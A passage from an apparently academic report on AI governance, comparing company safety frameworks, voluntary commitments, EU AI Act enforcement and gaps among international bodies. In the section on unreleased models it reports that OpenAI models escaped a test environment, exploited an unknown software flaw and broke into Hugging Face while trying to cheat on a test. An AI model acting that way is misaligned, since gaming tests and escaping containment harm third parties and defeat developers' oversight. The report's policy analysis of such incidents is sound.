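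The scores were based only on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A company received a point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise, even if it had kept the promise in private. A company with an excellent but undisclosed programme against insider threats would therefore receive zero, the same as a company with no programme.

The researchers used only the companies' own publications because the companies had made their promises in public and said they favoured transparency. This rule also treated the companies equally, since each could raise its score by disclosing more, whereas leaks and press reports would have covered some companies much better than others. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. A zero therefore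 means that the public has no evidence of compliance, though the company may have kept its promise.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent in the paper's summary and 23 per cent in its results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which scores zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. With only 16 companies in the average, that is enough to account for the six points. Whichever figure is right, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. Companies did little better on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, because a reward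 works only if people know about it.

Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92 per cent, but this is too high because half of the companies received the points without making any models that produced images or sound. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, and such reports also serve as good advertising.

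Companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies had partly promised the White House to continue what they were already doing. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed company practices.

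### What the published frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks that companies published under the Seoul commitments. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100 per cent. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

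The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is too much), treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Finding | Analysing | Treating | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
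| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

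The median score is a low 18 per cent, but older industries took decades to reach the standard used, and the researchers describe it as an aspiration. A more useful comparison is with what other AI companies had already put in writing. A company that had adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap was widest in governance, where the best provisions together would have earned 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. Board committees and internal auditors are well established, so the companies could have adopted more of them.

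Some of the gaps are basic. No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. None said what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. Measures against losing control of an AI system were the weakest safeguards, with a median score of 6 per cent, and consisted mostly of research the companies hoped to do.

The scores measure what a company wrote, which can differ from what it does. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests. A company may also do more than it writes down. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, but they may find it easier to promise strict measures that they don't expect to need soon. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The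 researchers disclose this and have published their reasons for every score, so others can check them.

The eight companies in both studies rank in nearly the same order in each, with only Meta moving by more than one place. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared companies' published conduct with a loosely worded text, while Stelling and colleagues compared the companies' own texts with a strict standard.

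### Signatories that published nothing

Only three of the first 16 Seoul signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed policies before they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in November 2025, judge that the other eight failed to honour their commitment, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai).

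Other lists count slightly fewer signatories as lacking a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six: the three Chinese companies, Inflection, the French company Mistral, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. It separately mentions IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. The Seoul text asked for a focus on severe risks, which neither document has, so eight seems the better count.

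Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

MiniMax and 01.ai signed only days before the deadline, so they had an initial excuse for missing it. Some signatories might also argue that they had nothing to report, because the Seoul text applies to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and theirs are some way behind. That would be consistent with the text, but it would make their signatures close to meaningless. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with the White House list, which gave the same duties to companies in very different businesses. Mistral may also have an unpublished framework, since it later signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies give their frameworks to regulators.

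### How the frameworks have changed

Companies can also weaken their published frameworks. The Seoul text allows them to change their approach if they explain the changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues tracked two companies' revisions in 2025 and found that several passages had become weaker without a clear justification.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" show vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had defined one dangerous ability as making AI research go substantially faster, for example twice as fast as between 2020 and 2024. Its next version dropped the figure and spoke of acceleration compared with "historical rates". It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models.

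Anthropic's framework similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without them. This makes sense for a single company, since withholding a model does little good when people can get the same help elsewhere, but it can go wrong when every company follows it. Suppose two companies may each release any model that adds no more than 1 unit of risk to what is already available. The first releases a model with a risk of 1. The second may then release one with a risk of 2, and the first may follow with 3, without either company breaking its framework. Under a fixed limit of 1, neither could have released the riskier models. The Frontier Model Forum responds that fixed limits put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors do not stop.

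In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. It explained that one company could not solve a collective problem by stopping alone, which satisfied the Seoul text's requirement to give reasons. The removal is harder to reconcile with the same text's promise not to develop a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. METR's policy director worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually and nobody would react. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further revisions of Anthropic's policy since the removal.

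The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. The frameworks have improved in other respects. Meta's April 2026 version adds the danger of losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind's version from the same month includes a lower tier of abilities to watch before they become severe risks.

### Which explanation fits

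Three explanations could account for this record. Companies may have chosen the most lenient venue, they may have signed everything and done little, or the texts may have asked for too little from the start. The Future of Life Institute's comparison allows a rough test of the first, because it lists which schemes each company joined, as of June 2026:

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Answered the G7 questionnaire |
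|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

A company shopping for leniency would join the weak schemes and avoid the strict ones. Meta comes closest to this pattern, since it skipped the G7 questionnaire and declined to sign the EU's code of practice. But the questionnaire only collects information about what a company does, without limiting it, and Meta did publish a framework, which was harder. Mistral did the opposite of what the theory predicts. It signed the EU's code, which is backed by law, but did not keep its main promise under the purely voluntary scheme.

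Alibaba and DeepSeek signed safety commitments in China but did not join the Seoul scheme. They may have been choosing a venue, but there is little evidence that they wanted leniency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit and that the companies' absence was not necessarily due to a lack of interest. Chinese regulators also require many public AI services to pass a security assessment before release, so the companies still faced oversight at home, although the assessments mainly cover content rather than catastrophic risks.

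The first explanation has a more basic problem. In the standard cases of forum shopping, one body can replace another, as the trade talks replaced WIPO. But a company that signed the White House commitments could also sign the Seoul ones, and signing one set did not release it from the other. Joining a weak scheme would help a company avoid a strict one only if governments or customers accepted the weak one as a substitute, and neither study looked for evidence that they did.

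The second explanation fits some companies, but not those that signed the most commitments. Ten companies signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Eight of them published a framework, compared with four of the ten that signed only at Seoul. Wang and colleagues gave the ten that signed both an average score of 63 per cent, and the six that signed only at the White House an average under 40. Companies that signed more generally did more, though Inflection, the clearest exception, signed both texts, scored 37 per cent and published no framework. The companies that signed both were also mostly large American developers with many staff to write policies, which may explain the whole difference.

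The commitments with the most support are weakly worded. In the White House document, companies "commit generally" to aims such as protecting children and advancing privacy. Wang and colleagues had to devise their own tests for these promises, and doubted whether such general promises meant much. The 12 companies with frameworks had kept the main commitment in the Seoul text, but they could do so with a document that committed them to very little, and half of them scored 18 per cent or less.

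The wording is only part of the explanation. The Seoul text plainly calls for a framework with thresholds, but eight companies did not publish a framework, and three of the 12 frameworks had no thresholds. A stricter text would probably have made little difference to these companies, since they faced no consequences for ignoring the existing one. It might also have attracted fewer signatures. The companies may have pressed for loose wording before they signed, but neither study examined the negotiations.

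A single world body might not have done better with voluntary commitments, because it would have had to persuade the same companies. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on the grounds that its competitors would carry on, and that reason would have applied to one list of commitments as much as to several. A single list would have been easier for outsiders to track. Anthropic publishes a page that matches its actions to each of its commitments and shows where the commitments overlap, and other companies could do the same with little effort.

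### From promises to law

The best reply to all this is that the commitments were meant to be temporary. Under the White House text, companies would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Zhang and colleagues cite an early argument by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, that voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, after working on it with METR. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions, 16 companies were asked in the Seoul text to do the same, and regulators then took up the idea. California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU's code of practice also calls for one. METR prints extracts from the California law and the EU's code beside the companies' policies,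 and they are clearly similar. Under all of them, developers are expected to define dangerous levels of ability in advance and say what they will do when a model reaches them.

One company tries something, others copy it, and governments make it compulsory once they have seen that it can be done. Defenders of polycentric governance would recognise this pattern. The overlap between the schemes probably helped, because each new text reused parts of the previous one. However, this sequence of events does not prove that the companies' commitments led to the laws. Lawmakers might have required frameworks anyway, and might have acted sooner if companies had not already been making promises.

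The laws are also weakened by the frameworks' vague wording. In California a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company could be fined for not letting outsiders test its safeguards if its framework says it "will" do so, but not if it says it "may". Such a law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. Anthropic now publishes a separate document for its legal duties, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing what it has told regulators.

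These laws also do not address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause development of the strongest models. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if other well-funded developers, including those in the United States and China, stopped at the same time and on terms everyone could verify. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

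## The EU's rules for AI models and how firms responded

The EU's AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The act uses this term for models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, whereas companies that break voluntary safety commitments face no fine. The EU is stricter than most places where AI companies do business, so it is a good place to check whether they practise regulatory arbitrage.

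### What the act requires of model developers

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

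The act calls these advanced models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is 6 times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of training tokens (words and word fragments). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the group.

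According to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, developers that give their models away can skip the technical documentation if they publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use, and the licence allows commercial use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The act describes these duties in general terms. Independent experts therefore wrote a code of practice with more detailed measures, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has three chapters:

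| Chapter | Whom it concerns | Duty it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it |
| Copyright | All providers | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft |

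Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance with the duties behind it "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories can expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

The EU's rules apply to developers that offer models in the EU, so one that moved from Paris to San Francisco would have the same duties as long as it kept its French customers.

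### Signing, refusing and signing one chapter

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. In September 2026, the running list on the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included 21 companies that had signed in full, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

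The list had 28 names in an April 2026 version of the page. Eight later disappeared and one was added, and the Commission gives no reason on the page. The shorter list probably does not mean that support is collapsing, because none of the eight is a well-known model developer and some may have found that the code did not concern them.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. If the code does go beyond the act, Meta could reject some of its measures and still obey the law. But Meta still had to meet all of the act's duties, and it gave up the easier way to prove that it complied.

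xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision on 31 July 2025. In the statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI said it supported AI safety, but it considered other parts of the act and the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

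xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which requires the most of developers, whereas a company shopping for leniency might have been expected to reject that chapter and sign the others. xAI may have expected this to take little extra work, because it needed a safety framework for its Seoul commitment anyway. Its choice also fits a wider pattern of companies resisting European rules on data and competition more than those on severe risks.

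None of the major Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, was on the list in September. They also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Meta did sign that code. In *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the lawyer Zhang Ying says that signing would help the Chinese companies in Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their strongest models, while not signing leaves them with higher compliance costs and less say over the rules. This is one lawyer's interpretation, but it suggests that a company can have reasons to avoid a European code that have little to do with how strict it is.

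### Products withheld from Europe

A company can also keep a product out of the EU. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release a multimodal version of its Llama model there, one that could handle images and sound as well as text. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", TechInformed reported. The AI Act had not yet taken effect, and the main obstacle was privacy law. European regulators had told Meta that it might be breaking that law by training models on its users' posts, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. Meta still released the text-only Llama 3.1 in the EU.

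*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, provides the best evidence on how often companies delay or withhold models. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. Meta did so most often, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

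The researchers then used public sources to find the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mainly data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but its rules for models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

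Companies have an interest in blaming regulators, so a count based partly on their public explanations may overstate the role of regulation. The comparison with Britain is more informative, because Britain kept much the same data protection law when it left the EU but had fewer delays. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, the way regulators applied the law affected companies more than its wording did.

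Only one of these delays affected the highest-ranked model at the time. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived in the EU 71 days late, though software developers could use the model there from the first day. Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its new AI assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rival services work with their devices. Apple said EU regulators' interpretation of the law would force it to give any company's assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps. It proposed an intermediary program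 to give rivals safer access, and wanted 18 months to phase it in while Siri AI was already available. The Commission did not accept this proposal.

A Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Newsday, 2026). Techopedia's *European Union Delays Make Siri AI Ground Zero* mentions "constructive" talks between the two sides in July.

Apple still planned to offer the assistant to Europeans on Mac computers. The Commission has applied the DMA's platform rules to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's, so Apple was withholding the assistant exactly where those rules applied. This makes Apple's stated reason believable, but it does not prove that Apple could not comply. A company that wanted to keep rival assistants off its phones might have made the same choice.

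None of this is regulatory arbitrage, because both companies gave up some sales in the EU instead of serving Europeans under another country's rules.

Some of the most serious interruptions of 2026 came from the US government. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, and the company briefly withdrew its Fable 5 model worldwide. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models by several weeks after the government raised concerns about cybersecurity. An American developer cannot avoid such measures by leaving a foreign market, because they come from its own government.

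### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines on model developers. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, notes that the Office can also have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine for breaking the duties on models is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

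Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion would have to spend €20 million to comply properly. The maximum fine would be €300 million, so if the company considered only the fine, breaking the law would save it money on average as long as the chance of a maximum fine was below one in fifteen. It could also lose access to the EU market, which could cost far more. But either threat works only if the AI Office can find violations, and its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

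The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes a change from the very cooperative supervision of the previous year. He had seen both approaches because his company represents model developers in the EU. The office now expected companies to have finished their documentation, appointed a representative where they needed one, and either signed the code or found another way to meet its requirements.

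Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain to the Commission how they prevented people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitored models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

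More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had either not published the required form about their training data or not answered earlier informal questions. That is a large number for a duty already a year old. Some may have been waiting for enforcement to begin. If so, delaying compliance without moving to another country was a common response to the act.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not answering. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them. The act protects confidential information in the replies, so outsiders may not learn soon whether the requests changed what companies do. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had already explained in July how its safety work followed the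 code. This suggests that the prospect of enforcement had some effect on signatories, at least on what they published.

### Unreleased models and downloaded ones

Market-access rules are weakest before a product reaches the market. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI had already released one of them, Sol, but not the other.

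Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) notes that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. It is therefore unclear whether the act's duties covered the unreleased model when it attacked Hugging Face. Some American states go further. Illinois's new law mentions development as well as deployment, but according to the article, the main disclosure duties in the American laws still begin with deployment.

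The gap is narrower for a model that a company intends to sell, because the code also asks signatories to assess risks during development. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But it may not be able to evaluate a model that the developer never intends to sell and uses only for its own research. A company that kept a model in-house to avoid the act would be practising regulatory arbitrage without relocating. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and companies normally test models before releasing them.

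Models that anyone can download cause the opposite problem. European companies increasingly use Chinese models with published weights, partly because they are cheap and partly because nobody can switch them off from abroad. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into some of its industrial software. The act applies to developers who make models available in the EU free of charge, but the Commission cannot effectively recall a model once companies have copied its weights onto their own computers. It may also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office or sales in Europe. Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to publish their weights, so avoiding EU enforcement is probably a side effect of their strategy, but it still allows less closely supervised models to reach European users.

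### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the rules for models came into force on time, but the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include software that marks exams or decides who gets a loan. An amendment adopted in summer 2026 moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices will start a year later than planned, on 2 August 2028.

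This could be an example of a race to the bottom. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, in a package meant to reduce the burden on European business and make it more competitive. The US government had criticised the EU's approach and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. In July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. In a policy paper on Europe, OpenAI (2026) welcomed steps to ease the compliance timelines for local companies.

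But the technical standards for high-risk systems really were late. The first took legal effect only in October 2026, more than two months after the original compliance deadline. Many national authorities were not ready either. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market supervision, which were due in August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao.

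The companies' letter also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, and the EU refused. This refusal is the best evidence for the second explanation. If governments had mainly feared that AI developers would leave, one would expect them to relax the model rules first, because those apply to the companies with the most attractive alternatives. Instead, they relaxed the rules that depended on missing standards, whereas the model rules had a finished code of practice.

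The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin some months after the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The final law made those latest dates the fixed start dates, so the duties will stay postponed even if the standards arrive early. This gave companies certainty, but also a longer delay than the standards alone might have required.

Late standards therefore seem to explain the postponement better than fear that companies would relocate. Many of the companies asking for a pause were large European manufacturers, which would find it harder to leave than software firms would. Competition probably still made governments more willing to accept a delay, as Abiri's account of deregulation without relocation would predict.

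A proposed change to data protection law may be a better test of whether companies' conduct has made EU law more lenient. In July 2026 the European Parliament was considering a separate bill to make data rules easier for AI developers to work with, as Markeviciute (2026) reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. Missing technical standards are not the reason for that bill, and it concerns the rules that have led companies to withhold models. If it passes, the case that companies influenced the law will be stronger, though governments could also conclude that the old rules were badly suited to language models.

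### Getty Images v Stability AI

Copyright law, unlike the AI Act, is tied to the place where the copying happens. In 2023, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London, where Stability AI is based. Getty accused the company of copying millions of photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

Getty dropped this claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Stability had used rented Amazon servers in the United States. The court therefore never decided whether the training would have been legal under British law.

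Getty also argued that the finished model was an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into Britain by offering it there. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store the photographs. Getty won only a limited ruling about some generated images that carried its trademarked watermark, and was later allowed to appeal on the infringing-copy question.

Stability trained its model abroad while keeping its headquarters in London. Developers have ordinary reasons to rent computing power from American cloud companies, which offer plenty of it, so this does not prove regulatory arbitrage. American law was also not obviously more favorable to Stability, and Getty sued it in the United States as well. But a company that did want to avoid British copyright law could use the same arrangement.

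The AI Act tries to stop developers from avoiding EU copyright rules by training their models outside the EU. EU law allows copyright owners to reserve their works from text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis that AI developers rely on. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The act's preamble says this applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training takes place, so that no company gains an advantage in the EU from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

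This rule gives copyright owners only limited protection. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself, and lawyers disagree about how far the EU can regulate copying in the United States. The act also does not make that copying an infringement of European copyright. If its case had arisen in the EU, Getty could have complained to the AI Office, which might have fined the developer, but Getty would not have received the money. The rule reaches companies that train abroad, but copyright owners depend on a small regulator to enforce it. This may be why the first requests about copyright went to so many companies.

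### Smuha's conditions after five years

In 2021 Smuha doubted that AI met the five conditions under which competition between regulators works well. The EU's experience since then shows more clearly whether AI meets some of them.

Power is still decentralised, but information about the rules has improved. Companies can read the code of practice and see who has signed it, and GovAI has measured delays that people used to debate using anecdotes. But Apple and the Commission could not agree on what the Digital Markets Act required after months of talks, so even a company with excellent lawyers may not know what complying with a rule will cost until it tries to launch a product.

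Governments can change rules faster than Smuha expected. The EU proposed and adopted the postponement in about eight months, which is quick for 27 countries. In the theory, though, governments change a rule after seeing how it works. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they applied, so it learned something about writing standards but not how the duties work in practice.

The cost of moving depends on what a company has to move. Stability's case suggests that training can take place almost anywhere with enough computing power, and so can be moved cheaply to avoid copyright and other rules tied to a place. Moving an entire company is still expensive, and under the AI Act it would bring little benefit. Consistent with this, companies have responded to the EU's model rules by signing, refusing, delaying, lobbying and withholding products, but there is no well-documented case of a developer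 relocating to escape them.

The condition that one country's rules have little effect on others looks further from being met than it did in 2021. During a test, OpenAI's models, one of which had not yet been offered to customers, broke into another company's systems. They could as easily have attacked a European hospital or bank, and the EU's power to keep a model off its market would not have prevented such an attack.

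## Countries and dangers that the existing bodies leave out

An AI model can damage computers in a country where nobody sells it, and the EU's rules give little protection against that. Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that a patchwork of international bodies could leave some dangers unaddressed. Such a patchwork can also leave out countries, so their people are exposed to a technology while their governments have no say in its rules.

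### Maps of the regime complex

Around 2021 there was a good case that AI governance was forming around the OECD, whose principles the G20 had taken up and which hosted the Global Partnership on AI. Governments had mostly assigned AI governance to existing organisations. This was quicker than founding new ones, but each organisation covered the parts that suited its mandate, and none was responsible for checking what was left out. The OECD had expertise but no authority over the others, so it could not assign the remaining work to anyone.

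Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg drew a much larger map in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a related conference paper, follows AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 and describes a regime complex by four dimensions. Roughly, these are:

- scale, or how many institutions there are;
- diversity, or how much they differ in kind, for example between treaties and industry groups;
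- density, or how far their members and subjects overlap;
- hierarchy, or whether some have authority over others.

According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the 2025 map showed no hierarchy and only a weak division of labour among more than a hundred institutions. Geith (2026) still calls the arrangements nascent and partly overlapping in *The AI governance regime complex*, a handbook chapter that compares AI with other transnational issues.

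These findings make gaps likely, even with so many institutions. If ten bodies could each take on any of five tasks, and each chose the one its members found easiest to agree on, all ten might write principles and leave accidents uninvestigated. In a hierarchy, a higher authority could tell two of them to switch tasks.

Technical standards are one of the crowded areas. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, shows that the number of AI standards from the ITU, the IEEE and ISO/IEC rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. The advisory body, a group of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general, complained that terms such as fairness, safety and transparency still had no agreed definitions.

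At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a tracker that sorts international initiatives by topic, lists none under compliance mechanisms. These are ways to verify that states keep an agreement on AI and to enforce it. The institute campaigns for stronger controls, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap. But Finland, Norway and their co-signatories also asked for an institution that could enable verification, which suggests they thought one was missing.

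The WAICO study also scored 15 instruments from 0 to 2 on how much they emphasise closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Six of the eight Western and like-minded instruments scored 0 and the other two scored 1, while six of the remaining seven scored 2. The bodies with the most developed institutional machinery therefore put the least emphasis on the issue that many poorer countries care about most.

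### The 118 countries outside seven initiatives

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence also counted how many of seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN each UN member had joined or endorsed. It chose the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

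Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) were in all of them, and 118 were in none. The excluded countries were very unevenly distributed among the UN's regional groups:

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
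| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

Participation was also concentrated among the countries that did take part. The initiatives had 211 places in total, counting each country once for every initiative it was in. Only 21 countries were in four or more initiatives, and they held 114 of these places, more than half. This is consistent with the concentration in Europe that Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg found by a different method.

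The choice of initiatives explains some of this. One of the seven is a G7 statement, and the G7 has only seven member countries, so no other country could have been in all seven initiatives. Leaving out that statement would not change the figure of 118, however, because the G7 countries also belonged to the other six.

A more important choice was to exclude UN texts. All of UNESCO's members had adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, and in March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Only 75 countries were in any of the seven initiatives, so more than 45 of the other 118 must have co-sponsored the resolution.

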